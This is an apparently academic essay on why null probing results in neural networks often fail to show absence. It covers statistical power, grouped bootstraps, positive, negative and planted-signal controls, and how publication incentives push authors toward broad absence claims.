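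The three terms correspond to the kinds of pairs that AUC compares. With probability *α²*, both examples are marked, and they are a distance *s* apart. With probability *2α(1 − α)*, exactly one is marked, and the distance is *s*/2. With probability *(1 − α)²*, neither is marked, and the probe ranks the pair correctly half the time. If 30% of inputs are marked (*α* = 0.3), perfect separation gives an AUC of 0.09 + 0.42 + 0.245 = 0.755. In this model no nonlinear probe can do better, because the unmarked inputs contain no information about their labels.

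Hai and Li tested this purity law on six models (four sizes of GPT-2, plus BERT and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct) and four attributes: gender, race, religion and age. When every sentence had a marker, all 24 combinations gave an AUC of 1.000. With 30% marked and 300 sentences in total, the scores fell to between 0.67 and 0.73, below the predicted value of about 0.755. They attribute the shortfall to training the probes on limited data. Across nine purity levels, the median error of the predicted curves was 0.015, even though they had estimated *s* only from the fully marked data.

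Larger probes didn't help. In 72 comparisons, a network with a hidden layer typically scored 0.015 lower than the linear probe, and another nonlinear method scored 0.068 lower. So when a large probe fails on a few hundred examples, its failure adds little evidence beyond a linear probe's failure.

Combining the law with the AUC formula gives a detectability threshold, the smallest purity at which an audit has a chosen power. For weak signals and a balanced test set of *n* inputs, a one-sided 5% test with 80% power needs a purity of about

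*α\* ≈ 5.1 / (s√n)*.

With *s* = 1 and 300 test inputs, about 30% of the inputs must carry a marker. Quadrupling the test set halves this percentage. Even when the markers are perfectly separated, the full formula requires about 9% of 300 inputs to carry one. These figures assume the ideal probe. In simulations, trained probes needed roughly 2 to 2.5 times the theoretical purity because they also had to learn the direction from the data.

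Hai and Li say that auditors should report "underpowered", not "unbiased", when they are below the threshold. This rule prevents a common mistake, but exceeding the threshold isn't enough to justify reporting "unbiased". A claim of absence also needs an upper bound below the margin, and the margin has to account for the ceiling on the score. If a researcher set the margin at an AUC of 0.80 and only 30% of inputs were marked, the true score would be below the margin however clearly the model encoded gender.

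The law is less certain to hold outside the experiment because text without gender markers may not be neutral. In all six models, a linear probe could perfectly separate occupations stereotyped as male from those stereotyped as female in sentences that mentioned no gender. Hai and Li avoided this problem by giving the unmarked sentences random labels. When they made the labels follow the stereotypes 75% of the time, the score no longer fell to chance as markers became rarer, and the curve no longer rose steadily with purity. An auditor using natural text would have to measure this leakage before relying on the law.

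### Examples that are not independent

The confidence interval formulas for accuracy and AUC assume independent test examples. Probing datasets often break this assumption, because researchers write a few templates and fill in different names, or take many tokens from the same text. If a probe misclassifies one version of a story, it will probably misclassify another with the same plot.

For groups of equal size *m*, the effective number of test items is about

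*n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)*,

where *ρ* is the correlation between the probe's successes on two items from the same group. Suppose the 2,000 items in the opening example came from 100 templates with 20 versions each, and *ρ* was 0.1. They would be worth only about 690 independent items. The upper bound would rise from 54.8% to 56.1%, and the claim of absence would fail. Ignoring the groups makes intervals too narrow, which leads to false claims of absence as well as false discoveries.

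A clustered interval does not require estimating *ρ*. In a grouped bootstrap, the researcher randomly draws whole groups with replacement, as many as in the original test set, recalculates the score, and repeats this thousands of times. The 95th percentile of these scores is a one-sided upper bound. The bound is unreliable when there are only a few groups, even if each contains many items, so a report should give the number of groups as well as the number of items.

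Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, used this method to measure how much activations add to other information when predicting whether a model's answer is wrong. One task had several answers to each prompt, so they resampled prompts and kept each prompt's answers together. Adding activations improved the AUC on that task by very small amounts, 0.0016 for one model and 0.0040 for another, but both intervals excluded zero.

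The right grouping depends on what the items share. In *Outcome Monitors*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) tested four AI models on the same 80 tasks. A task that is hard for one model is often hard for the others, so they resampled the 80 tasks rather than the 320 individual results. The same reasoning applies to probes when a researcher pools scores from several layers or models tested on the same texts.

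Dependence can also change the chance level. In a later experiment, Sion used pairs of puzzles in which the correct answer switched between two candidates, and at first planned to count how often a probe got both right. Two independent guesses would both be right 25% of the time. But a probe that always gave opposite answers to the two puzzles, in random order, would get both right 50% of the time. Sion discovered this in simulations before recording the activations, and switched to accuracy on single puzzles, where chance was 50%.

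The new test treated each family of related puzzles as one unit. It calculated how far each family's average was from chance, then randomly reversed the signs of these differences many times to estimate the results expected without a signal. The probe's accuracy was 52.1% across 141 families (p = 0.18). Sion does not claim that this shows the signal is absent.

### Folds and seeds

When researchers have few examples, they often use cross-validation. They divide the data into, say, five parts called folds, train the probe on four and test it on the fifth, and rotate until every example has been tested once. Related examples must stay in the same fold, or the probe will be tested on near-copies of its training examples.

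Even with proper grouping, the scores are not independent, because any two training sets share most of their examples. Hai and Li measured the effect by running their whole procedure on random features with no signal. Cross-validation made the standard deviation of the AUC 1.17 to 1.31 times as large as the formula predicts. A test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% had an actual rate of 7–11%.

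Repeating the procedure with different random seeds, which change how the data are divided, can make matters worse. When Hai and Li used five seeds, treating the five scores as independent experiments, which divides the standard deviation by √5, produced false alarms 22–37% of the time. Averaging over seeds reduces the noise from the random division but adds no new examples. They brought the false-alarm rate below 5% by multiplying the standard deviation from the formula by 1.4. The same power then requires about twice as many examples, so a single held-out test set is simpler when data are plentiful.

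When the seed changes the model under study, the sample size for a claim about the training method is the number of training runs. *A Controlled, Internally Audited Negative Result* (2026) compared ways of training a detector of fake videos, with three training runs for each. With videos as the units, the comparison had 80% power to detect a difference of about 0.9 AUC points. With training runs as the units, the difference had to be between 1.5 and 1.7 points for the same power. The first figure applies to claims about those particular detectors, and the second to claims about the training method. Similarly, probing one trained network on thousands of texts can show that a property is unreadable in that network, but it gives a sample of only one for a claim about networks trained that way.

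## Positive controls that show the pipeline can detect a known property

A researcher can check that the pipeline works by running it on a property the model is known to encode. This test, called a positive control, can reveal software faults such as mismatched labels, which a larger test set won't. If the control fails, a low score on the target property is not evidence that the model lacks that property.

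For the stories where Anna and Ben pass a key back and forth, the researcher could train the same kind of probe on the same activations to predict another fact about each story. Success would show that the activations came from these stories, that the labels match the activations, and that the training code can find a signal. The pipeline might still miss a property that is rarer, has a weaker signal, or is encoded differently by the model.

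A positive control tests only the steps it shares with the target. Suppose one script writes the control labels as it saves the activations, while the target labels come from a separate file. The control would pass even if the rows of that file were in the wrong order. The control and the target should therefore use the same label file, data split, scaling and search over settings.

*Form, Not Content?* (2026) tested whether small code models could learn to repair their own errors, and reported a null result. The same result would have appeared if the adapter, a small set of extra trained weights, had never loaded. The plan therefore required a direct check that the adapter changed the model's output under a fixed random seed, and that switching it off restored the original output exactly.

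### An easy property of the same inputs

The simplest control is a property that any working pipeline should find, such as the identity of the current token. The researcher sets a pass mark in advance, then trains the main experiment's probes to detect this property, using the same stories and cells. Every story about a key ends in a full stop, so the identity of the last token doesn't vary and can't serve as the control here. The researcher could instead vary the object and train the probe to distinguish stories about a key from stories about a coin.

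A positive control catches gross faults with little effort, but if the control is too easy, passing it is little evidence that the pipeline can detect a weaker signal. In the Gaussian model from the discussion of training data, a probe trained on 300 stories in 5,376 dimensions would be 99.7% accurate on a control whose classes lie eight standard deviations apart. A probe trained the same way on a target whose classes lie two standard deviations apart would be only 59% accurate, although an ideal linear probe would reach 84%.

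*Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information* tested whether routing signals, which record how an image model combines its internal components, help predict the model's errors beyond what its outputs already reveal. As an easy control, the researchers gave further features of the output to a linear probe that already had the model's confidence, and its predictions improved in all 22 groups of models. But the study also used probes with a hidden layer, which this control did not test. When the researchers planted an artificial routing signal worth 0.005 nats, a simple before-and-after comparison with the hidden-layer probes missed it in all 20 runs in each of two settings, although some of the gains in the easy control were no larger than that.

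### A property matched to the target

A better control resembles the target property in how rare it is, where the model would represent it and how hard it is to work out, since these all affect detection. In the key stories, the characters could also carry the key between the kitchen and the hall, and the control would be the room where the key ends up. Like the key's holder, its room has two possible values, changes several times and is settled only near the end.

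The researcher then matches the details:

- **Rarity.** If Anna ends up with the key in only 10% of stories, the researcher drops stories from the control set until one room is equally rare. Both probes should train on the same number of examples per class.
- **Position.** The sentence that settles the room should come as far before the probed token as the sentence that settles the holder.
- **Difficulty.** A simple rule, such as picking the last room or person named, should do about equally well on both properties. The model should also answer questions about them about equally well.

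The researcher needs independent evidence that the control property is present in the cell, because otherwise a failed control could mean either that the pipeline is weak or that the property is absent. Correct answers show that the model can determine the room, but it may do so at a later layer. A stronger test is to replace the activation at that cell with one from a story that ends in the other room. If the model's answer changes to match, the cell carries the information.

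Even a control carefully matched to the target property can mislead, because researchers can match only the features they think of. For example, the model might store the room along one direction and the holder as a combination of two. Researchers can also choose an easy control unintentionally, by trying ten and reporting only the one that passed, so they should report every control they tried.

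A positive control that closely matches the target property can reveal faults that an easy control misses. Sion found such a fault by trying the failed probe design on an easier question of the same form.

### Planting a signal of known strength

Natural controls have whatever strength the model gives them. To find the smallest signal the pipeline can detect, the researcher can add one artificially. Let *h* be an activation, *y* a label of +1 or −1, and *u* a direction of length 1. The altered activation is

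*h′ = h + (δ/2) y u*,

which moves the two classes a distance *δ* apart along *u*. The procedure has five steps:

1. Assign labels at random, in the same proportions as the target's labels.
2. Plant the signal in both the training and test activations.
3. Rerun the whole analysis, including scaling, the choice of penalty and the final decision rule.
4. Repeat with new labels and directions, perhaps 200 times, and record how often the pipeline detects the signal.
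5. Do this at several strengths, including zero.

The planted-signal curve plots the detection rate against signal strength. At zero strength, the detection rate is the false-alarm rate. The smallest detectable signal is the strength at which the curve reaches the chosen power, usually 80%.

To compare the curve with the margin, the researcher needs both in the same units. One option is to express each strength as the accuracy of the best possible linear probe. If the original activations are Gaussian with covariance *Σ*, that accuracy is

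*Φ(Δ/2)*, where *Δ = δ√(uᵀΣ⁻¹u)*.

Estimating *Σ* takes many activations, but the labels are random, so the researcher can use any number of similar stories without labelling them.

The Gaussian model gives an idea of the curve for the key stories, using a difference-of-means probe:

| Best linear accuracy on the planted signal | Average score after training on 300 stories | Detected with 300 training and 60 test stories | Detected with 20,000 training and 2,000 test stories |
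|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (nothing planted) | 50% | 5% | 5% |
| 55% | 50% | 5% | 28% |
| 60% | 51% | 6% | 99% |
| 66% (the margin) | 52% | 8% | over 99% |
| 80% | 57% | 25% | over 99% |
| 91% | 66% | 79% | over 99% |

With the original 300 training and 60 test stories, the smallest signal the pipeline can detect is one that an ideal linear probe could read with about 91% accuracy, compared with a margin of 66%. The pipeline would detect a signal at the margin in only 8% of runs, barely above its false positive rate, so its null result is uninformative. With the larger sample, the smallest detectable signal falls to about 58% accuracy, well below the margin.

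The researcher should also plant a signal at the margin, one that an ideal probe could read with 66% accuracy, and count how often the pipeline wrongly classifies it as absent. With the small sample, the trained probe would pass the equivalence test against 66%, and so produce this error, in about 74% of runs. With the larger sample, the error would occur in nearly every run, because the trained probe's accuracy would average about 60%.

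A better test compares the real score with the scores from the planted runs. With the larger sample, about 95% of runs with a signal at the margin would score above 58%, so a real score of 53% would be good evidence against a signal of that size and form. With the small sample, 53% would be a typical score for a signal at the margin.

### Two published curves

*Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information* measured detection rates for a more sensitive test. The test compares a probe's improvement with the improvements it shows after the routing values have moved between examples in a way that roughly preserves their relationship to the outputs. These are the rates for two image models, DeiT and Swin:

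| Planted gain (nats) | Linear, DeiT | Linear, Swin | One hidden layer, DeiT | One hidden layer, Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.5% | 2% | 0% |
| 0.001 | 16% | 25.5% | 4% | 2% |
| 0.002 | 43% | 64.5% | 12% | 6% |
| 0.005 | 95.5% | 100% | 38% | 16% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 92% | 42% |

Based on interpolation between the rows, the linear probes reach 80% power at about 0.004 nats on DeiT and 0.003 on Swin. The hidden-layer probes need about 0.009 nats on DeiT and never reach 80% on Swin. If the margin were 0.005 nats, a null result would be informative from the linear probes but not from the hidden-layer probes.

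The curve has to describe the complete decision rule. When the researchers also required the real routing values to beat random noise, the linear probes' detection rates at 0.005 nats fell from 95.5% to 66.5% on DeiT and from 100% to 81% on Swin.

Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, used planted signals to interpret a different kind of null. Truong tested whether fifteen measurements of a small network, taken at various points in training, could be used to match points from separate training runs where the network would respond similarly to a temporary change in training. The measurements improved the matching by 16.1%, but 30% of placebo runs, in which part of the measurements was shuffled between training runs, did at least as well.

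Truong then added a known signal at increasing strengths. At strength 0.5, about 20% of placebo runs still matched or beat the result, and at strength 1 fewer than 2% did. On a common scale, the test became reliable at 0.710, while the corresponding signal in the real measurements was 0.092. In the abstract, Truong calls insensitivity an unlikely explanation for the null, but that applies only to signals at or above the threshold, and Truong makes no claim about weaker ones. The measured signal was nearly eight times weaker than the threshold, so the test may well have been unable to detect it.

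### Planted signals that are too easy

Adding a signal to saved activations does not test the step that saved them. The pipeline would detect the signal even if the activations came from the wrong layer or the real labels were in the wrong order. The researcher can instead add the signal at an earlier layer while the model is running, or keep the original test and add a control that uses an easily detected natural property.

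The planted signal may also have a simpler form than the real one. In the formula above, it shifts every example by the same amount along one direction. A real property might leave a trace in only a third of the stories, or depend on a combination of two directions, as disc colour does in Othello-GPT. The researcher can plant these kinds of signal too and report a separate curve for each. A signal of a given length also tends to be easier to read along a random direction, because real activations often vary mostly along a few directions and a random one tends to contain little noise.

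*SeqMaestro* (2026), a system for finding features of nucleotide sequences that predict a biological outcome, leaves the data unchanged and simulates the labels. It generates them from five real features with a logistic model, then checks whether the analysis ranks those five at the top. A probing study could similarly generate labels from a direction along which the activations already vary. This keeps the activations realistic, but other features that correlate with the chosen ones will also predict the labels, so the method can measure whether the pipeline detects a known property but not how often it produces false positives.

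Planted controls should also test whether the pipeline can return a result that would contradict the paper's claim. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) estimated how steeply a model's behavioural loss grows along different directions. The estimated exponent was the ordinary value, 2, in every direction. Before looking at those results, the researchers had planted one direction with an exponent of 2 and another with an exponent of 4, and the estimates were 2.00 and 4.00. The second estimate showed that the estimator did not always return 2.

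### Passing controls with too few trials

Positive controls can pass in a study that is far too small for its question. Zhang and Yao (2026), in *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back*, ran an analysis on people that closely resembles probing a neural network. They used brain recordings from 31 listeners to predict how each had rated short pieces of music.

They first checked the recordings. A brain rhythm that should be stronger at the back of the head was stronger there in all 31 listeners. Blinks appeared at the recorded times, and the brain responded to the start of each sound. As a control for each listener, they predicted how far through the session each trial occurred, which should be possible because alertness and electrode contact drift over time. The prediction worked for 29 of the 31 listeners.

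They then tested eight rating scales per listener. Of the 248 tests, nine were significant at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce about 12. Removing eye-movement artefacts made the individual control more sensitive (29 listeners passed, up from 26) but reduced the number of significant results from 13 to 9, so the null result looked well supported.

However, each listener had contributed only about 30 rated trials. Zhang and Yao simulated data with the same correlations between brain measures, added associations of known strength and ran the same analysis. With 30 trials, they detected a correlation of 0.40 only 10% or 13% of the time (the paper gives both figures). Reaching 80% power would take 314 trials per person for a correlation of 0.40 and 1,364 for 0.20. They concluded that the individual-level analysis was uninformative about correlations below roughly 0.5. They also warn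 that a negative result can be uninformative even when it is accompanied by positive controls.

They checked this with real data from 75 other listeners, whose brains certainly responded to simple tones. The analysis detected the response in 72 of them (96%) with about 240 tones per listener, but in only 53% with 30 tones. Probing studies can run the same check by reducing a natural control's dataset to the target property's sample size.

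The study also shows that a control itself can be wrong. The check for a response to sound failed at first because it covered only the first 300 milliseconds, while the response peaked at 452 milliseconds. Following the original rule would have meant discarding valid data. In another dataset, none of 94 participants passed both individual controls, and Zhang and Yao withdrew the analysis instead of reporting a null result.

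### A model trained or built to carry the property

The most demanding control uses a model that the researcher has trained or built to carry the target property itself. For the key stories, the researcher could fine-tune a copy of the model to name who holds the key, check its answers on new stories and run the original probes on it. Saving copies at 60%, 70% and 80% accuracy would give a rough curve of probe results against the model's accuracy. As with the matched control, the researcher must confirm that the copy contains the answer in the cell under study.

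Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, used a trained control to support a null about self-reports. Earlier work by Tagliabue, Dung and Berg found a direction in models' activations associated with pain. Ferrara added this direction while models read and answered neutral tasks, then asked in a new turn whether anything had changed. The options were pain, sadness, fear, a push with no emotional character, and nothing. Ferrara tested Qwen2.5-32B on 120 tasks with three wordings and four strengths, with and without the earlier work's adapter, which removes trained denials of feelings. In 2,880 trials with the pain direction, the model never chose pain.

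In this study, a linear probe on the activation just before the report distinguished pain from sadness with at least 99.6% accuracy, so the information was available when the model began its report. When the model reread its altered answer without the added direction, a probe reached only 62–69%.

To check that a report could express this information, Ferrara trained an adapter on 80 tasks to name the added direction. The text was identical in every condition, so the model could get the answer only from its activations. The adapted model was right on all 40 new tasks when the wording matched that used in training. This rules out an unusable question format or a scoring fault as the cause of the null. But for the 32-billion-parameter model, Ferrara trained this control only on the version without the earlier adapter and tested it only at the three higher strengths.

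Ferrara acknowledges that training may have created the ability to report the state, and a further test on smaller models makes this a serious possibility. An adapter trained on six directions correctly named five new directions in at most 6% of trials with the training wording. In the smaller Qwen model, it labelled sadness as "pain" every time. The control therefore does not show whether the original model has any way to report the state.

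The same problem affects probing. Fine-tuning a model to name the key's holder may produce a stronger or more linear signal than the original model has. If the probe failed on the fine-tuned copy, that would reveal a serious weakness in the pipeline, but success might only show that the probe can read a signal that fine-tuning added.

A model or system built by hand avoids some of this uncertainty, but the test can still be too easy. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) constructed 24 physical systems, each with a known simpler description. Its acceptance test passed all 24 correct descriptions, but only 17 passed when the software had to find the descriptions itself. A probing control is too easy in the same way if it runs at a layer already known to work while the target requires a search across layers.

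### Negative controls

A pipeline can also pass a positive control because it often reports false positives. In *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information*, one comparison detected a planted signal in 16 of 20 runs, but it also reported a signal in 11 of 20 runs where none was planted. A null study therefore also needs negative controls, in which the property is known to be absent.

The usual negative control shuffles the labels and retrains the probe. Jiang shuffled them between whole sequences, which preserved the patterns within each one. On three tasks, the average accuracy of these control probes was within 0.003 of what position alone would predict, while the real probes scored between 0.94 and 1.00. Retraining is necessary because the fitted probe also varies, and Braun found that resampling only the test items understates the variation in the result.

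Shuffling can be the wrong control for testing what activations add to a baseline, because it also destroys the relationship between the two. The routing study instead kept the real data and generated new correctness labels from the model's confidence alone, so the routing values could add no information. Hidden-layer probes still showed a gain in 308 of 600 tests, because the study stopped training based on accuracy but scored the probes by prediction error. Changing the stopping rule removed these false positives, but the resulting comparison missed every planted signal of 0.005 nats.

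In Truong's study, the real measurements improved the matching by 16.1%. A placebo that preserved the measurements' relationship to ordinary quantities such as training loss typically improved it by about 11%, and pure noise improved it by 3%. Using pure noise as the baseline would have made the real gain look much more impressive.

Negative controls can also show that an apparent detection is spurious. In one of Ferrara's tests, the pain direction stayed on while Llama answered the question. At the highest strength, Llama named pain in 37.8% of reports about itself. With the same direction on, it also named pain in 38.3% of trials when judging a neutral passage presented as someone else's writing. The added direction was affecting its judgements of emotion in general, so the 37.8% figure is not evidence of self-report.

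### A null without a positive control

Negative controls cannot establish sensitivity, because a pipeline that never detects anything passes all of them. *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (Panossian, 2026) reports a carefully randomised study that did not establish its sensitivity. The study tested whether two language models would turn a psychological theory into more similar programs when given it as explicit instructions instead of connected prose. In each of 16 blocks, a random bit from a public source determined which version went in which slot. The models wrote 320 programs, and Panossian compared how the programs' outputs changed when their inputs changed.

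One main measure was how often two programs for the same theory were more alike than two programs for different theories. Scores ranged from 0.469 to 0.523. Chance was 0.5, and the registered threshold was 0.80. The study had three negative controls, and later checks ruled out two technical causes of the null result in the study's first part. But Panossian states that nobody registered or ran a positive control, so "there is no measured floor on what this instrument could have found."

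It is therefore unknown whether the format had no effect on this measure or the measure could not detect one. The measure may have been too insensitive, since between 68% and 96% of the recorded changes in each output were exactly zero. In the second part of the study, another measure showed a difference in one planned analysis (p = 0.00125), but in the other the effect was smaller than the registered minimum. So the apparatus could detect a difference, but it is still unknown what would change the first measure.

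A positive control could have used pairs of programs with known similarity. Panossian could have copied a program, changed a few of its coefficients and checked whether the measure scored the pair as similar. Changing more coefficients each time would have produced a detection curve.

### Can a control match an unknown property?

A sceptic can object that nobody knows how the model would encode the target, so nobody can build a control that matches it. In Othello-GPT, for example, whether a square is empty would have seemed a good control for the colour of its disc, since both depend on the same board and moves. But a linear probe could have detected empty squares and still failed to detect colour, because the model stored colour relative to the player about to move.

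This is a sound objection to an unqualified claim of absence. A narrower claim can withstand it, such as that the pipeline found no linear signal and would have detected one at the margin in at least 80% of runs. Anyone who suspects another form of encoding can ask for a planted signal of that form. In Othello, planting a label as the product of two directions would have shown that linear probes miss such codes, however strong the signal.

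A varied set of controls can also support a broader but less certain conclusion. Suppose a pipeline detects 18 of 20 properties whose signals are about as strong as the margin, and has a 5% false positive rate. If the target resembles those properties, a null result is 9.5 times as likely when the target is absent as when it is present (95% against 10%). If the pipeline detects only four of the 20, the ratio is about 1.2, and the null result is almost no evidence of absence. Both ratios assume that the target resembles the controls, so the controls should include the encodings that would be hardest for the probe to detect.

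## How publication incentives favour overstated absence claims

Suppose the researcher with the key stories takes every precaution and establishes that linear probes on the last token at layer 12 score below the 66% margin. This result is sound but hard to build a paper around. The broader claim that language models do not keep track of who has what would attract far more readers, though the evidence for it would be much weaker.

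The argument that publishing pushes authors from the first statement towards the second has three steps. Conferences and journals rarely publish a plain null result. A null restated as a discovery about the model stands a better chance. So the conditions that limit the claim drop out between the results section, the abstract, the title and later citations. For the key stories, that might go as follows:

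| Place | Wording | What has dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Results | Linear probes on the last token at layer 12 score below 66% on two-character stories | Nothing |
| Abstract | The model does not linearly encode who holds an object | The layer, the token, the margin and the kind of story |
| Title | Language models do not track possession | The model and the probe family |
| Later citation | Language models cannot follow simple stories | The property itself |

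Most of the evidence for this argument comes from economics, political science, psychology and research on animals. There is strong evidence that null results rarely appear in print and that their wording shifts towards claims of absence, but little evidence on whether rewording a null result this way helps to get it published.

### Plain nulls are hard to publish

In *The Null Result Penalty*, Chopra, Haaland and colleagues (2022) asked 480 economists to judge short descriptions of studies, loosely based on real papers. Each economist read four, and each description was randomly assigned a main effect that was either large or close to zero. In one, an $8,000 grant to students from low-income families raised the degree completion rate by either 6.6 or 1.1 percentage points. The sample size and standard error (2.9 points) were the same in both versions, so the null result was as precise as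 the positive one.

The economists judged the null versions 14.1 percentage points less likely to be published, a drop of about a quarter, and rated their quality 0.37 standard deviations lower. Journal editors penalised nulls about as heavily as PhD students did. In a second experiment, 95 graduate students and early-career researchers rated the null results 1.27 standard deviations less precise, although the precision was identical. The publication estimates are opinions about what journals would do, from the 3.4% of invited economists who responded, but such opinions probably influence whether researchers write up a null result.

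Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026), in *It must be very hard to publish null results*, used a language model to classify 101,475 political science articles published since 2010. Of the 39,820 that used statistics, 94% reported at least one non-null finding in the abstract, and only 1.7% reported nothing but nulls.

To judge how odd that is, they estimated how common nulls should be. They assumed that three-quarters of the hypotheses are true, that a test detects a true effect 25% of the time (an estimate from earlier work), and that 5% of tests on false hypotheses come out positive anyway. The share of tests that give a null is then

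*1 − 0.75 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.80*.

A study with five independent tests, each with a 20% chance of a significant result, would find nothing significant about a third of the time (0.8 to the power of 5). Null-only abstracts are so rare that a study finding only nulls would have just a 3.8% chance of being published with any of them in its abstract. The figure changes with the assumptions, but it stayed below 10% across the range Briggs and colleagues tried. Their data cannot separate the effect of journals rejecting nulls from that of authors never submitting them.

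Authors do some of the filtering by not submitting their null results. In 2024 the publisher Springer Nature surveyed 11,069 researchers for *The state of null results*. Among those who had obtained null results, 30% had submitted them to a journal. Of those who had submitted, 58% said a journal had accepted their latest such submission, though some had tried several journals first. The survey has no comparable figure for positive results.

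Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, describes a comparable count in machine learning, from McGreivy and Hakim's review of 82 articles that used machine learning to solve equations for fluids. Researchers reported beating standard numerical methods in 93% of the articles, and 79% of those reports relied on weak baselines. McGreivy and Hakim concluded that researchers almost never publish when machine learning does worse than standard methods. Their review is closer to probing than political science is, but it concerns whether a method works, not what a network represents.

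### What makes a null publishable

Many null probing results appear in papers that also report positive ones. Briggs and colleagues estimate that when a political science study has at least one significant result, each of its nulls has only about a 5% chance of reaching the abstract. A null is presumably more likely to get there when it adds to the main story, as the failed linear probes on Othello-GPT did by making the success of the nonlinear ones more interesting.

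When a null result is a paper's only finding, it needs something else to interest reviewers. The reviewing guidelines of NeurIPS (2026), a leading machine learning conference, set a high bar for papers submitted under the heading "Negative Results". Authors must do more than observe that an experiment failed. They have to support the result with deeper analysis, either through proofs or through careful experiments and conjectures about the cause. The result should change how researchers approach an important question. It must also be surprising, which the guidelines explain as running "counter to a popularly held understanding".

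The demand for analysis is good because a researcher who had to explain the 53% score on the key stories would have to check whether faulty labels, small samples or badly chosen layers could also have produced it. Sion did this for the failed route probe and found that the measurement was at fault.

Requiring results to be surprising is riskier, because the conditions attached to a null result often make it unsurprising. Few people have any opinion about layer 12 of a particular model, but many believe that language models can follow a short story. A null result therefore contradicts a popular belief when it is stated without its conditions.

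The guidelines give an example of a negative result that is rigorous and important but unoriginal: "A linear classifier cannot separate a nonlinear decision boundary". This is close to the correct explanation of the first Othello null. Linear probes could not read whether a disc was black or white because the network stored the colour as a product of two other facts. Put that way, the result is true and, by the standard of the guidelines, unoriginal. The statement that the network has no linear representation of the board is more striking, and false. (Nobody knew the explanation in 2022, and nothing suggests that publication pressure shaped the wording of that paper.)

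The guidelines do not require broad claims, and a narrow null can be surprising, such as when a probe fails at the one token where everyone expects the answer to be. Authors can also submit a null under the general heading, which has no special requirement for surprise. The idea that authors respond by widening their claims is therefore an inference about human behaviour. In the Springer Nature survey's one relevant anecdote, a medical researcher in Denmark spent two years sending a null result to a dozen journals. One accepted it after the authors changed the angle to a "slightly less negative perspective". That revision made the paper more hopeful, but there is no sign that it broadened the negative claim.

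Chopra and colleagues found evidence against this. They told some of the economists that experts had predicted a large effect. The economists rated a null that contradicted this forecast as 6.3 percentage points less likely to be published than a null with no forecast (95% interval 1.1 to 11.4). So surprise alone does not seem to make a null easier to publish, at least in economics. NeurIPS would require an explanation of why the effect was missing, which the descriptions did not give, so the two findings may be compatible. The claim that restating a null as a surprising discovery makes it easier to publish is plausible but largely untested.

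### Surprising absences are more often wrong

If a conference favours surprising null results, it will also favour wrong ones. Suppose that laboratories probe for 100 properties, of which 70 are present, using probes with 60% power and a 5% false positive rate. On average, they miss 28 of the 70 present properties and correctly find nothing for 28.5 of the 30 absent ones. About half of their null results are therefore false negatives before any selection.

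Now suppose experts would have given half of these properties a 10% chance of being absent and the other half a 50% chance, and that both estimates are accurate. This gives 5 + 25 = 30 absent properties, as before.

| Experts' probability of absence | Properties tested | Present but missed | Absent, nothing found | Failed probes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 18 | 4.75 | 79% |
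| 50% | 50 | 10 | 23.75 | 30% |
| All | 100 | 28 | 28.5 | 50% |

If only the absences that experts thought unlikely are publishable, readers see only the top row, where nearly four in five absence claims are wrong. This can happen even if every laboratory reports its results honestly, because publication selects the cases in which a missed signal was the most likely explanation.

Surprising positive results have the same problem, but it is less severe in this example because the probes' false negative rate is much higher than their false positive rate. If a property had only a 10% chance of being present, a positive result would be wrong 43% of the time.

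More sensitive probes would greatly reduce these errors, but at 95% power, about a third of the surprising absences would still be wrong. Reducing that share to one in ten would take about 99% power, compared with 89% for properties on which experts were evenly split. A conference that requires negative results to be surprising should therefore also require unusually good evidence that the probe was sensitive. The NeurIPS demand for deeper analysis partly meets this need, although the guidelines do not mention power.

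The calculation assumes that the experts are well calibrated. If they are too confident that properties are present, claims of surprising absences are correct more often. If the true chance of absence were 30% rather than 10%, half of these claims would be wrong. But the calculation also assumes that each claim covers only what the probe tested. If an author extends the claim to other layers or models, it can be false in more ways.

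### How the wording changes between results and title

Farrar and colleagues (2023), in *Reporting and interpreting non-significant results in animal cognition research*, examined 283 articles whose title or abstract included a negative statement based on a non-significant test. They classified the wording of the result in each part of the article. They counted "there was no significant difference" as correct and "there was no difference" as a claim of no effect.

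| Part of the article | "No effect" | "Not significant" |
|---|---|---|
| Results section | 41% | 52% |
| Abstract | 63% | 26% |
| Title | 84% | 0% |

The remaining descriptions were ambiguous or hedged, or referred to similar groups or small effects. Only 44 of the titles contained a negative statement, so the last row is based on few cases.

More tellingly, authors describing the same test changed "not significant" to "no effect" between the results section and the abstract far more often than they did the reverse. Of 119 results called non-significant in the results section, 67 became "no effect" in the abstract. Of 92 that began as "no effect", 12 became "not significant".

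Farrar and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for the overstatement, word limits and the incentive to make bolder claims, but they cannot distinguish between the two with their data. Some authors may also use "no difference" as shorthand and expect readers to understand it. When authors drew a conclusion in the abstract that went beyond the result, 71% hedged it, usually with a word such as "suggest".

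The pattern extends beyond animal research to psychology. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, read the discussion sections of 599 articles that mentioned a non-significant finding, drawn from ten psychology journals. They estimate that 81% of such articles treated the finding as showing no effect. In 58%, the authors extended this to people in general, as in "men and women do not differ". Only about 5% discussed the possibility of having missed a real effect in any detail.

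The 81% is probably on the high side. When an article contained several statements, the coders chose the one they thought best revealed the authors' understanding, which was often the mistaken one. They also counted softer phrases such as "the groups were similar". Two coders agreed 79% of the time on whether a statement was a misreading, but only 58% of the time on which of the three categories it belonged to. But an earlier study with a stricter definition, *Quantifying Support for the Null Hypothesis in Psychology* (Aczel and colleagues, 2018), still classed 72% of 137 non-significant findings in the abstracts of three journals as misread. When Aczel and colleagues reanalysed the findings with Bayes factors, fewer than 5% provided strong evidence for the null.

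Political scientists also seldom offer evidence that rules out a meaningful effect. In the articles that Briggs and colleagues classified, 18% of abstracts reported a null result, but only 0.42% claimed to have ruled out a meaningful effect, with either an equivalence test or a tight confidence interval.

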